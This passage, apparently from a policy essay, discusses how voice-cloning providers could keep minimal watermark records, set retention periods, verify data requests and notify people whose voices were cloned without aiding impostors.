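A provider can avoid much of the privacy risk of tracing by storing only each clip's watermark number, the account that made it and the time. Investigators who already have a suspicious clip could then ask which account made it, but nobody could search the records for what people had said. The law should require a court order before a provider reveals the account holder's identity, except perhaps when somebody's life is in danger.

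No study seems to have established how long providers should keep these records. Moratti and other Italian targets went to prosecutors within days, while the messages from Susie Wiles's impostor became public after several weeks. Six months would cover cases like these, but not the oldest messages in the FBI's December 2025 warning, which dated from 2023. Keeping everyone's records for years is hard to justify for the occasional old case, but investigators could ask a provider to preserve particular records for longer.

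Short retention periods are more workable when people report impersonation quickly. Quick reporting has also worked well against financial fraud, where banks can stop payments. Seth reports that India's system for reporting such fraud had helped save more than 111 billion rupees by June 2026. A provider can't retrieve a secret an aide has revealed, but it can close the impostor's account and preserve the evidence while the aide's office warns others the impostor may contact.

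Providers should have a staffed contact point that relatives and donors can use as well as police. They should also verify requests for customer data by calling the requesting agency on a number they have found themselves, because an impostor could pose as an investigator to get the data.

The duty to notify the person impersonated is the easiest to justify, but it may be the hardest to carry out. A scheduler who learns that someone has cloned her voice can warn the minister and agree with him on a secret word. But a provider may have only an unnamed recording, and Kato's results show why it shouldn't guess the speaker's identity from similarity alone. It should notify people when a consent record, a complaint or an investigator has reliably identified them. Police may need to delay the notice briefly to avoid alerting a suspect, but a long delay would leave the scheduler's colleagues exposed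 to the impersonator.

The recipient must also be able to tell that the notice is genuine. Hackers stole John Podesta's emails using a fake security alert, so a notice about a cloned voice should contain no link and tell the recipient to contact the provider through its official website.
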